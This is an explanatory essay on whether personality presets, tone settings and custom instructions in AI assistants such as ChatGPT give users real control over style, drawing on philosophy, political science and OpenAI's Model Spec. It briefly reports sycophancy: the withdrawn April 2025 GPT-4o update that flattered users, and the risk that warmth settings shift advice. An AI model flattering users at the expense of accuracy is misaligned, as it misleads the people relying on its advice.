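# Personality presets and tone controls in AI assistants: does choosing a style give users control over taste?

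## What the style controls are and what complaint they are meant to answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language, each in a recognisable manner. The companies that make them decide much of that manner, and some also let users adjust it. The controls range from a short list of ready-made personalities, called presets, to a blank box for written instructions.

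An OpenAI help page shows how ChatGPT answers the same question in each of its presets. The question is "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" With the Efficient preset, the answer opens "You are assuming intent from silence" and adds that an hour without a reply is not unusual. The Cynical answer includes the line that people "ghost their own laundry longer than that". The Friendly answer begins with "Probably", adds that this is no moral failing, and compares the worry to a loose tooth.

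The presets give nearly the same advice, which is that an hour of silence means nothing and isn't worth reading into. The answers differ in length, sympathy and jokes. These are matters of taste, meaning a judgement about how an answer should sound and read. OpenAI adds that a preset doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules, and that it shouldn't affect things the user asks ChatGPT to produce. For example, a user who has selected Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs should get plain code without chatty remarks.

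### How an assistant gets its manner

In pre-training, engineers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a legal brief or a forum quarrel, and it has no settled style. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, notes that models with little further training are especially ready to adopt whatever persona a prompt describes. Even so, pre-training already reflects people's taste. The developer selects the data, a step the review places first in the chain of design choices that produces a chatbot's persona. The people who wrote the texts supply the phrasing, mostly with no assistant in mind.

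Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Staff first give the model example answers to imitate. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and a judge marks the better ones. Those marks determine a reward score, which is used to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. If the judge slightly prefers cheerful openings or bulleted lists, perhaps without noticing, each comparison pushes the model a little toward them.

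The judge may be a researcher, another person, or a model. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from Lambert's course on post-training, collects the few public descriptions of the process. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wrote in 2024 that its researchers closely check how each trait they add changes the model's behaviour. In the procedure Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described, she wrote out the traits, and the model invented user queries that would bring a trait into play, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the trait. No human rated anything in that procedure, so human taste entered through the wording of the traits. Staff also edit the training data directly, for instance by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly".

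Users also have some limited influence here. Companies collect thumbs-up ratings and run A/B tests, in which two groups of users get different versions and the company compares the results. But a thumbs-up rates only one answer, and the company decides how to turn millions of these ratings into a general style. This can go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI tuned an update of its GPT-4o model on such ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users absurdly.

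OpenAI is open about using human judgement to shape how its models behave. In an advert for a post-training job, it asks for applicants with "strong taste for model behavior" who can explain why one response feels natural and another does not.

A system prompt is text that the company puts in front of a conversation to tell the model how to behave, and users usually don't see it. A preset consists partly of such text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes some of the prompt behind Nerdy, a preset the company has since retired, including the line that the model "must undercut pretension through playful use of language". A preset can also involve training, and OpenAI had built a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy manner at that stage.

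OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, shows more fully how a style reads as an instruction. OpenAI likens the guide's sample prompts to ChatGPT's presets. Under the Professional sample, the model must keep a "cordial but transactional" relationship with the user and not remark on the user's spelling. Under the Efficient sample, it must leave out opinions, emojis, greetings and closing remarks. OpenAI decides what professional and efficient sound like in ChatGPT, but developers at other firms can decide this for the products they build on its models.

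Of these stages, post-training seems to have the strongest effect on a model's persona. Lambert says prompting gets "shockingly far" but is not stable, and he reports an experiment from *Open Character Training* (2025), which he wrote with Maiya, Bartsch and Hubinger. The team gave models personas through a system prompt, steering (altering the model's internal state as it runs), or further training. They then told the models to break out of character and used a classifier to identify the persona from the output. The prompted personas broke easily and steering worked unevenly from model to model, while the trained personas remained detectable. Different starting models also ended up with similar personas after the training, which suggests that post-training can override much of the effect of pre-training.

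In one of Lambert's examples, a small open model is asked where to buy steroids. Its sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all decline, each in its own style, much as the ChatGPT presets give the same basic answer about the unanswered message. It is hard to know how closely this matches the commercial assistants. Lambert says that as of mid-2026 the public literature had barely explored character training, and that the real work happens inside the big laboratories.

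### Five kinds of control

All of this has happened before the user types a word. What the user then has, in ChatGPT, is five ways of pushing back.

Users choose presets and characteristics from fixed lists. A user picks one preset, either Default or one of six others, and it applies to every chat, including old ones. A characteristic is a single trait that the user can set to more, less or default. OpenAI announced the characteristics in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, with four traits: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Seven presets and four three-way settings make 567 combinations.

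But OpenAI defined what each setting means. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that less warmth means a more emotionally neutral tone at the same length, and that turning emojis up adds only slightly more of them. None of the four traits controls humour or length. A user who wants shorter answers has to accept the rest of the Efficient style or write the request out.

Custom instructions are free text that ChatGPT applies to all chats, so a user can write a style request once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* lists limits of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans. A request made within a conversation ("shorter, and no bullet points") is also free text, but it normally applies only to that conversation.

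Free text lets a user ask for a style that nobody at OpenAI thought of, but the user has to be able to describe it, and post-training shapes how the model responds to the description. OpenAI says it uses information from people's custom instructions to teach the model to adapt to them "without overdoing it". OpenAI therefore decides how much adaptation is too much, which is also a question of taste.

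Memory differs from the other controls because users set only part of it directly. They can tell ChatGPT to remember something, which becomes a saved memory and works like a short custom instruction. The system infers the rest from past chats and other sources, without the user choosing from a list or writing text for the purpose. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the software as selecting which remembered preferences and details are relevant to a given answer. Users can correct or delete what they find, or switch the feature off, but the summary they can inspect leaves things out, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

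The controls can also conflict. OpenAI says a saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional replies, may override or weaken a preset that it conflicts with. A user could therefore select Quirky, get sober replies, and not know why. The inferred preference may suit the user, but it is a stretch to say that the user chose it.

### The complaint, and devolution as an answer

Style controls are meant to answer the complaint that a small staff sets the manner of a product for more than a billion people, who never agreed to its taste. In August 2025, the team that shaped the personality of OpenAI's models had roughly 14 researchers, according to a staff memo seen by TechCrunch and cited in TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025). OpenAI was then moving the team into its larger post-training group. On 29 September 2026, the company put its weekly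 users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same number for ChatGPT on stage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

Neither number is very reliable. The headcount is a year older than the user figure and leaves out product staff and anyone who rates answers, and the user figure is OpenAI's own. But even if the true headcount were 500, the complaint would barely change. It also doesn't depend on the taste being bad, since a user can enjoy the default and still have had no part in setting it.

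Ghosh and colleagues make a related but different complaint, which is that an assistant speaks in a single voice at all. They argue that one friendly, authoritative assistant handing over finished answers discourages users from thinking for themselves, narrows their beliefs and flattens cultural differences. They propose showing several personas on the screen at once. Presets don't do that, because a user who switches from Default to Cynical still gets one voice at a time. Ghosh and colleagues also say that popular chatbots hide the choice of persona from the user, but this is out of date for ChatGPT, which has a selector in its settings under Personalization.

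The style controls respond to the complaint about who decides by letting users decide for themselves. A user who dislikes emojis, for example, can turn them down. OpenAI wants to go further than the present settings. Its job advert *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* describes a team that studies how individual users want ChatGPT to behave, with the aim of models that "feel uniquely tailored to each user".

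Users' power over ChatGPT's manner is devolved, meaning that a central authority, here OpenAI, has handed it down and can change the grant or take it back. The UK Parliament did the same when it set up the Scottish Parliament by an act of 1998 and kept its own power to make laws for Scotland. Devolved power can be real and extensive, and people in Edinburgh do govern with it, but the centre keeps a say that it would lose in an outright transfer. OpenAI sets the extent of users' control and can withdraw parts of it, as it did when it retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026.

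A company that lets users make choices about taste may still control any or all of the default style, the list of styles on offer, and the underlying voice.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's default style "clear and neutral", but its sample answers are not especially neutral. Asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT in its Default style replies that "some ants are basically tiny mushroom farmers", and it greets a request for a space-themed game with a rocket emoji. Many people will like that, but it is a taste, and users get it unless they change the settings. The characteristics also seem to be adjusted relative to the default, so if OpenAI made the default warmer, a user's "less warm" setting would presumably become warmer too.

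Whoever writes the menu of presets and characteristics decides which styles users can choose and which traits they can adjust. There is a Cynical style, for example, but no solemn one. A text box lets users get around the menu to some extent, so it gives them more control than a longer list of presets would.

The underlying voice, meaning the habits of phrasing and manner that training gives a model and that persist whatever the setting, is harder to see. OpenAI's sample answers about the unanswered message may show it. In the Default style, our brains like to fill the silence with theories. In Cynical, the brain fills it with plot twists, in Friendly it fills in blanks, and in Quirky it spins a tiny silence into a Greek chorus. The advice in Candid is not to fill the gap with a story. Five of the seven styles share this idea, and the Cynical and Quirky answers open with nearly the same words.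 OpenAI picked these samples for a help page, and its staff may have edited them, so they can't establish much about the model, but they show how a habit could survive a change of preset. A user could ban talk of brains in custom instructions, but only after noticing the habit, and someone who stays with one preset never sees the other six answers.

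## When a choice of styles would make company-set taste legitimate

The idea that style controls answer the complaint about company taste depends on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable people differ about how an answer should sound.
2. Where reasonable people differ, the person affected should decide.
3. The controls let that person decide.
4. So the company no longer imposes its taste.

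The conclusion is about legitimacy. A power is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, which is a separate question from whether it is used well.

All three premises are largely true, but each has limits. Even without those limits, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because a company that lets people decide can later take that choice away.

### Are some people better judges of style?

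David Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* that some judgements of beauty are better than others, although he accepts that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a quality of the object. He writes that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would be as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's feeling can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One likes it apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume thinks writing also has qualities that some readers detect and others miss. His good judge has strong sense and a delicate palate, is practised, has compared many examples, and is free of prejudice.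 His standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

On this account, the people who tune an assistant have a decent claim to set its style. They compare model answers as part of the job, and the applicants OpenAI advertised for sound a lot like Hume's critic. The references to brains filling silences in ChatGPT's sample answers are easy to miss in any one answer, a bit like the taste of the key in Hume's wine cask.

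Hume also gives a reason to distrust quick approval from users. He says some florid writing pleases at first but soon grows tiresome, and readers then rate it much lower. Users usually give a thumbs-up on a first reading. When OpenAI tuned a GPT-4o update on such ratings, it produced a flattering model that few people wanted.

But a company can't establish that its staff are good judges merely by hiring them. Hume concedes that where to find true critics, and how to tell them from pretenders, are embarrassing questions. He treats them as questions of fact, on which people must offer their best arguments and tolerate those who disagree. He also wants critics to set aside any friendship or rivalry with the author, which is hard for people judging their employer's product. Hume also counts lasting admiration as evidence, citing Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London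 two thousand years later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too recently for its style to have passed that test.

Hume then concedes that some differences of taste are blameless on both sides, because they come from temperament or from the manners of an age and country. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Readers also differ in whether they like concise or expansive writing, and tenderness or teasing. Hume thinks that no standard can decide between such preferences, and that a critic who approves of only one kind of writing is wrong.

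Reasonable people differ about length, warmth and humour, which is roughly what ChatGPT's presets vary. They differ much less about stock phrases, padding, or jokes in the wrong place. Hume judges every piece of writing partly by how well it serves its purpose, and by that test a quip in an answer about a biopsy result is probably a fault, even if the user has selected Quirky. Many such faults come from the assistant's underlying voice. Few users want a switch for them, and most would be happy for someone with good judgement at the company to remove them.

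This argument relies heavily on one essay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that readers who concentrate on that essay get a distorted idea of how Hume's views on beauty fit into the rest of his philosophy. The distinction between faults and blameless preferences seems sound whether or not it fully represents Hume's views.

### Should the reader decide?

When people's tastes differ and nobody is wrong, there is an obvious case for letting the person who reads the answers choose. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that people may legitimately disagree about conversational norms, and that training a model on pooled feedback is unlikely to represent them all. They wrote before ChatGPT had this sort of personalisation, but expected it to come.

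Kirk and colleagues also point out that assistants already fit somebody's taste. Developers at the time typically relied on fewer than 100 paid raters, mostly in the United States. In one dataset they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Those figures are old, but when a model ranks its own answers, as in Amanda Askell's procedure for Claude, the taste may come from even fewer people.

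The case for individual choice is weaker when the choice affects other people. Kirk and colleagues distinguish preferences about communication, such as length, formality and technicality, from values and ideology. They worry that assistants fitted to each person's values would reinforce people's biases and, across millions of users, help to polarise a society. A preference for short answers seems unlikely to have these effects.

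A request for warmth, for example, is harder to classify because the model may also become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A user can reasonably choose a friendlier assistant, but that choice doesn't cover side effects that nobody mentioned, such as a change in the advice.

For this reason, Kirk and colleagues propose limiting personalisation through three tiers. National or supranational authorities would set fixed restrictions at the top, the company could add its own restrictions or requirements in the middle, and users would set their own requirements at the bottom. Users would decide most questions of style, but the company would still decide how much room to leave them, so even a scheme designed to favour personalisation is a form of devolution.

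In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler (2003) call it obviously false that almost everyone almost always chooses what is best for them. They expect people to choose better where they have experience and good information, as with ice cream flavours, than where they don't, as with medical treatments. Choosing a style is more like choosing ice cream, because the user sees the result in seconds and can change it back.

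Even so, one experiment they describe suggests a useful check. Researchers showed employees the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled investment portfolios: their own and two that copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. A company could test style presets the same way, by giving users unlabelled answers in their chosen preset and in several others. If most users liked another preset better, being able to choose would have benefited them less than they supposed. They might still value having chosen, which counts for something, but that is a weaker defence of offering presets than saying they give people what they like.

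### Somebody has to write the default

An assistant needs a default style before the user has changed any settings. Sunstein and Thaler describe a similar problem for a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to do her customers the most good, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own. Nobody would advocate the random order or the harmful one. She may be unable to match what customers would choose on their own, however respectful that sounds, because if the order changes what they pick, they may have no settled preference.

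Pension plans suggest how strongly a default can affect people's choices. In one study that Sunstein and Thaler cite, initial enrolment in a workplace savings plan rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employers enrolled people automatically and let them opt out. Most of those people stayed at the automatic contribution rate of 3 per cent, which fewer than 1 per cent of employees hired earlier had chosen. Pensions involve forms and large sums of money, so these percentages don't apply to a tone setting. Only usage data from the assistants can show how many people keep a default style.

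A default can also affect the people who do change it. Sunstein and Thaler report a study that asked people how much they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying in a road accident. Some first saw a figure of £25 and others £75. For one size of risk, the most the first group would pay was £149, while the least the second group would pay was £232. If starting points affect preferences about tone as they affect willingness to pay, then the default influences how much warmth a user wants as well as how much a "less warm" setting delivers. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

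If OpenAI made every new ChatGPT user pick a style before the first chat, it would still write the options and decide their order. Sunstein and Thaler consider the equivalent for pensions, where forced choice raised enrolment above the opt-in level, but not as far as automatic enrolment did. They add that requiring a choice is itself a decision made on other people's behalf, and that it irritates those who would rather not choose.

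None of this makes a default illegitimate. Sunstein and Thaler defend people who set defaults, since a cafeteria director has to put something first and nobody can fairly blame her for that. They ask her to aim at her customers' welfare and to leave them free to take something else. This answers any objection to the mere existence of a house style. But their list of four strategies omits the one a business has most reason to adopt, which is to put first whatever earns the most. What makes people come back to an assistant may or may not be good for them.

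Individual choice can't settle what the default should be, because everyone who hasn't chosen gets the same one. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has argued that when people disagree about values, developers should look for principles of alignment that people with different moral views could accept as fair, without first settling which view is true. His subject is morality, but the approach suits style quite well. Suppose, in a version of John Rawls's famous thought experiment, that people had to agree on rules for an assistant's manner before knowing whether they would prefer chat or brevity. They would probably insist on an easy and obvious way to change the style, and on a default that few people find unbearable. It is less clear that they would insist on a vote, since many people would rather not spend time on such details.

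### Who writes the list

In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz develop an argument from their 1962 paper "Two Faces of Power". They say that scholars who look for power only where people openly make decisions miss the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues, which they call nondecision-making. For example, a town council might vote freely on every motion before it while someone else keeps awkward motions off the agenda.

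A style menu fits this description in some respects. Users can decide how many emojis they get, a choice that carries very little risk for the company. But none of ChatGPT's four adjustable characteristics controls how readily the assistant agrees with the user, and no preset offers an assistant without any personality. Even if everyone used the menu, no one could tell from their choices how much demand there is for the settings it lacks.

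But by Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition, OpenAI may not have much power here. A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B complies for fear of losing something that matters more. In their example, a sentry levels his gun and orders a man to halt. The man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped without the gun, so the sentry has exercised no power over him. Likewise, a user who is content with ChatGPT's default isn't yielding to anyone, and OpenAI doesn't punish users who are discontented. Its effect on both groups looks more like influence, which Bachrach and Baratz distinguish from power by the absence of a threatened sanction.

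They add a case that supports the company even more. If a president sends Congress only bills he thinks it will like, their passing doesn't give him power over Congress. A company that offers only the styles it expects people to want could make the same argument, and a menu based on good research might reflect users' tastes more than the staff's. But outsiders can't tell from the menu whose tastes it reflects.

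Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, makes a related criticism of the idea of nondecisions, arguing that it confuses cases where somebody covertly controls the agenda with cases where a system's ordinary bias keeps an issue off it. OpenAI may have deliberately excluded a solemn preset, left it out because nobody asked for one in a survey, or overlooked it. The distinction matters for deciding whether to blame OpenAI, but it matters less to the person who wants solemn answers, because the preset is missing in every case.

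The best reply on the company's behalf is that nobody needs every option. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person needs an adequate range of options to live autonomously, not an unlimited one. Every list of styles leaves something out, and an omission doesn't by itself oppress users.

Whether a range of styles is adequate depends partly on how much the styles differ. Two settings that differed in ways people cared about would offer more choice than ChatGPT's 567 combinations of settings if those all produced small variations on one manner. Custom instructions also help the company's case, because users can ask for a style that the menu omits, such as "solemn". If the model then gives solemn answers, and keeps doing so for more than a few replies, the omission hardly matters.

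### A choice the company can take back

Even if the range of styles were excellent and everyone used it, users would have it only as long as the company allowed. This matters a great deal under a Roman idea of liberty that the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) describes in *Domination and Subordination*. A free person could choose within a standard range of choices, protected by law, regardless of what other people wished. A slave with a kind master might do as he pleased all day, but he was still unfree because he needed the master's permission. Modern philosophers in this tradition call the slave's condition domination, and they hold that any degree of it makes a person somewhat less free.

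In this view, a company can be generous to its users and still dominate them. Adding more presets to ChatGPT, however many, would give its users more choice but no assurance of keeping it. Kirk and colleagues list a "sense of ownership" of the technology among the possible benefits of personalisation, but users could have that sense even if the company could take away every option they had.

The comparison with slavery is meant to identify a structure, and it would be grotesque as a measure of how bad the situation is. British devolution has the same structure, which lawyers have had to work out in detail. When Westminster gave the Scottish Parliament the power to make laws, it kept its own, and section 28(7) of the *Scotland Act 1998* says that the grant "does not affect the power" of the UK Parliament to make laws for Scotland.

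In *Altering the Effect of Section 28(7) of the Scotland Act 1998* (2024), Iain Jamieson, a retired government lawyer who led the team that instructed the drafting of the act, traces the later history of those words. At first people thought the subsection stated the obvious. Lord Sewel told the House of Lords that he expected a convention to develop under which Westminster would not normally legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. It did, and in 2016 Westminster wrote the convention into the act as subsection (8). But in 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that it was still a political convention, which courts will not enforce.

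The court then gave subsection (7) a broader effect than its drafters had expected. Scottish legislators had wanted certain regulations, made under UK acts but within devolved areas, to take effect only with Scottish ministers' consent. In 2018 the court decided that this would limit the UK Parliament's power to make laws for Scotland, and so was beyond the Scottish Parliament's competence. In 2021 it applied similar reasoning to a Scottish bill on children's rights. The version that became law in 2024 imposes a duty on public authorities that doesn't cover many of their functions under UK acts, even where the subject is devolved. Jamieson explains that Scottish and UK legislation have become so intertwined that it is hard to know in advance what the Scottish Parliament may change. The Scottish Parliament can't clarify subsection (7) itself, because the act prevents it from amending that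 subsection. Scottish Legal News' *New report examines what Supreme Court decisions mean for devolved law-making* covers a report with the same complaint, that the court's reading has made it harder for devolved governments to pass laws even in areas that are normally theirs.

So Westminster's retained power restricted the grant in daily use, even though Westminster abolished nothing. Something similar may be true of an assistant. Training shapes how a model responds to the controls, so OpenAI could keep every control and still change what it does by releasing a new model.

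The comparison is imperfect in two ways, which have opposite implications for legitimacy. Scottish voters elect members of the UK Parliament, so they have a say in central as well as devolved power, while ChatGPT's users elect nobody at OpenAI. But users can leave ChatGPT more easily than anyone can leave the United Kingdom.

Pettit's objection also has more general replies. Pettit notes that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role this idea of freedom should play in deciding what the state and the law ought to do. Other critics say it is so strict that citizens would always count as unfree, because enough of their neighbours could always combine against them. A more direct reply is that this idea of freedom covers a standard range of choices, and it isn't obvious that the tone of a company's software belongs in that range. People don't normally think a publisher dominates them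 just because it could stop printing their favourite magazine.

That seems right for most users, but it is less convincing for someone who has built a working routine, or something like a friendship, around one style and loses it overnight. OpenAI could protect these users without giving them ownership of the style, by promising notice before it withdraws one or by keeping old styles available for a fixed period. Such a promise would resemble Lord Sewel's convention if it were only a policy, and would come closer to what the Romans had in mind if users could enforce it in court.

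### Leaving and having a say

Competition is the companies' strongest defense against the charge of domination. A user who dislikes ChatGPT's taste can switch to Claude or Gemini, which gives OpenAI a reason to be careful. Sunstein and Thaler accept that a cafeteria with rivals can't serve terrible food for long, but they add that its director may still have a lot of freedom, because customers often have no firm preferences about the things she decides. The same seems true of style. Few people will switch assistants because theirs uses too many bulleted lists, especially if it has stored months of memories about them. And if rival assistants all ended up with much the same style, switching would achieve little.

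Leaving is also different from having a say, a distinction the economist Albert Hirschman described as exit and voice. A dissatisfied customer can take his business elsewhere, or stay and try to get the product changed. Choosing a preset is a kind of small-scale exit. The user leaves the default style without leaving the company, and the default stays the same for everyone else.

OpenAI can count the people who switch to Efficient and make the default terser in response. But the count doesn't show why they switched, and the company decides how to interpret it. Presets might even reduce the pressure to change the default, because the people who dislike it most can switch in a minute and then have little reason to complain on behalf of those who never open the settings.

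A say over style may be worth having because the company's control reaches so many people, even if it affects most of them only slightly. Bachrach and Baratz measure power by its scope (the range of values it affects), its weight (how much it affects them) and its domain (how many people it reaches). A traffic policeman's power over a citizen, for example, may extend only to the citizen's driving. OpenAI's control of ChatGPT's manner is similarly narrow in scope, and its weight is slight for most people, who are not much bothered by an unwanted exclamation mark, but its domain is more than a billion people.

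A power has to meet a lower standard when the stakes are low. A government can choose the typeface of road signs without a referendum, for example. But AI assistants reach so many people that a slight push in one direction on what they read, and perhaps on how they write, could add up to a change that no individual user would notice. And the stakes are low only while style stays separate from substance. An assistant does serious harm if its flattery persuades someone not to see a doctor.

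Another defence of company taste is that a coherent voice needs an author, and most readers prefer a novel by one person to one by a committee. Hume observes that the parts of great works correspond to one another, and that a critic must be able to take in the whole to judge them. If a million people voted on greetings, jokes and sentence length separately, the winning combination could easily be one that none of them would want to read. A small team with a clear idea of a character might well write something better.

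This argument is persuasive about how to write a style, but it doesn't establish who should appoint the writer or that there should be only one. Novelists need no mandate from their readers because the readers can choose from thousands of other novels. An opera house lets its director control each production, but its board can decline to renew the director's contract. A company could similarly let a few people with a good sense of tone draft the default style, and give users some say in choosing between complete drafts or in setting the brief. Trials of public input are a better way than philosophy to find out whether that works in practice.

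### Five questions for the evidence

How much control a given menu provides depends on facts about users, models and companies, so philosophical argument can't settle it. Five questions cover most of those facts.

1. **Do people use the control?** Low use has more than one explanation. A person who stays with the default may like it, as the soldier liked obeying sentries, or may never have found the settings. To separate the two, researchers need to know what users are aware of, and what they do when they get a different default.

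2. **Is the range adequate?** The number of settings is a poor guide. It is better to ask whether people with different blameless tastes can each get answers they are happy with, and whether a written request works when the menu offers nothing suitable.

3. **How deep does it reach?** A setting might change the greeting and leave the underlying voice alone. It might also reach too far, and alter accuracy or advice when the user asked only for a change of tone.

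4. **Can the company withdraw it?** Formally the answer will nearly always be yes, so the details matter more: how much notice users get, whether they can keep an old style, and whether a new model changes what an existing setting does.

5. **Do users have a say over it?** This includes the default and the list of options as well as the individual's own settings. Surveys and ratings give a company information about what users want. A say requires more than that, such as a commitment to act on the result or to explain publicly why it didn't.

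The answers won't all matter equally. For something as minor as emoji use, a wide range of styles and an easy exit could be enough, even if users have no say over the default. The last two questions matter more when people depend on a particular style, or when it affects what the assistant tells them.

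## What company documents say about who decides how an assistant sounds

OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* on 16 February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old and users were sharing answers they considered biased or offensive. OpenAI explained that human reviewers rated possible answers under guidelines the company wrote, and met its staff weekly to discuss them. It proposed three changes. It would improve the default so that as many people as possible found ChatGPT useful "out of the box" and felt that it respected their values. It would let each user customise the assistant "up to limits defined by society". It would also look for ways to take public input, because it believed that many decisions about defaults and hard limits "should be made collectively".

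OpenAI's reason for sharing these decisions resembles the complaint about company taste. The company says that making them all by itself, or building one system for everyone, would break a promise in its charter to "avoid undue concentration of power". By this reasoning, customisation is only part of the remedy, because someone who adjusts her own assistant doesn't change the default or the limits. That is presumably why OpenAI made a separate proposal about those.

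OpenAI didn't explain how society would define the limits, and its efforts to collect public input were at an early stage, so OpenAI defined them in the meantime. It warned that extreme customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". When ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause was a change to the default rather than customisation by users.

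In 2023, OpenAI also proposed letting users customise more than tone. It called the proposal "Define your AI's values" and expected to allow answers that its own staff strongly disagreed with. The menu that ChatGPT users eventually got lets them decide much less, with settings for things like warmth, headers and emojis.

In *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide*, Boucher (2023) points out that OpenAI wanted access to AI, benefits from it and influence over it to be widespread, but didn't mention ownership. Boucher compares influence to voting for a feature on a company's website, while owners decide what gets built and how. The comparison is harsh on OpenAI's proposal for collective decisions, which went further than taking suggestions, but it fits customisation, because users decide only within what the owner has built.

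### Why executives gave up on a single default

In 2025, people at OpenAI said repeatedly that one default couldn't suit everyone. The company said so in April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, in explaining the GPT-4o update it had withdrawn. In August, after complaints about the manner of the newly released GPT-5, Sam Altman posted on X that OpenAI was working on a warmer personality for it. He added that the real lesson for the company was that it needed to offer each user more customisation.

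Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in November 2025 that ChatGPT, with more than 800 million users, had far too many for one approach to suit everyone. She also argued that customisation should have limits. If she could edit her husband's traits, she wrote, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which she thought was clearly a bad idea.

In March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led the team that shaped the models' personality, wrote that employees of AI labs should not be the arbiters of what people may create. She was writing about image generation, where the hard cases involve offence and harm. The principle seems easier to apply to tone, since refusing someone short answers is harder to justify than refusing an offensive picture.

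Altman and Simo make a good argument for more options, but somebody still has to write the default. Altman's post, for example, called for individual choice but also announced a new default for everybody. OpenAI kept the 2023 idea of collective decisions in other work. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public survey, opens with the statement that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

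### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company said that people should be able to understand and discuss the practical choices involved in shaping a model.

The Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that determines which prevail when they conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes five levels in the February 2025 version. In later versions, the top level is the root, the rules in the Spec that only OpenAI can change. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built a product on the model, then the user's, and finally guidelines.

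Each rule in the Spec also has a level, which determines who can set it aside. The two lowest levels are user and guideline. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a user can override a user-level principle only explicitly, while a guideline is a weak default that context alone can override, even if nobody asks.

Suppose a bank builds a help desk on one of OpenAI's models and instructs it to be formal. If a customer asks it to talk like a pirate, it should stay formal, because the bank's instructions take priority over his. If the bank hasn't specified a tone, the model should do as he asks. If neither has specified one, the model uses OpenAI's default. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* says developers can adjust communication style, among other things, provided the changes don't conflict with OpenAI's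 safety rules. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation has no outside developer, so only OpenAI's instructions take priority over the user's.

Style is therefore near the bottom of the ranking, so users usually get the style they ask for. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* calls the chain of command an "extremely military analogy". The analogy is odd for tone, which users usually decide despite having the lowest rank.

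But users have this authority only because OpenAI grants it in a document that OpenAI can rewrite. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as one of three things it must do to achieve its goals. This gives the company its own reason to care about a joke that goes wrong, even when the user asked for jokes.

### What OpenAI deleted in October 2026

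On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition, describes the kind of guidance this was. One section described a default conversational manner that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and how to adapt it. Another gave advice on formatting and delivery, including bullet points, code snippets and spoken conversation.

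The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions, so they have to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend and value.

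OpenAI applies the same thinking to style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a good way of answering depends on language, culture and the individual, and that the model should treat a user's feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, likewise concludes from OpenAI's list of changes that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

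This argument is sensible because directness that seems efficient in one language can seem rude in another, and it would be hard to write detailed rules that avoided this everywhere. A long list of style rules written by staff in San Francisco is also exactly what people who complain about company taste object to, so deleting it looks like a concession.

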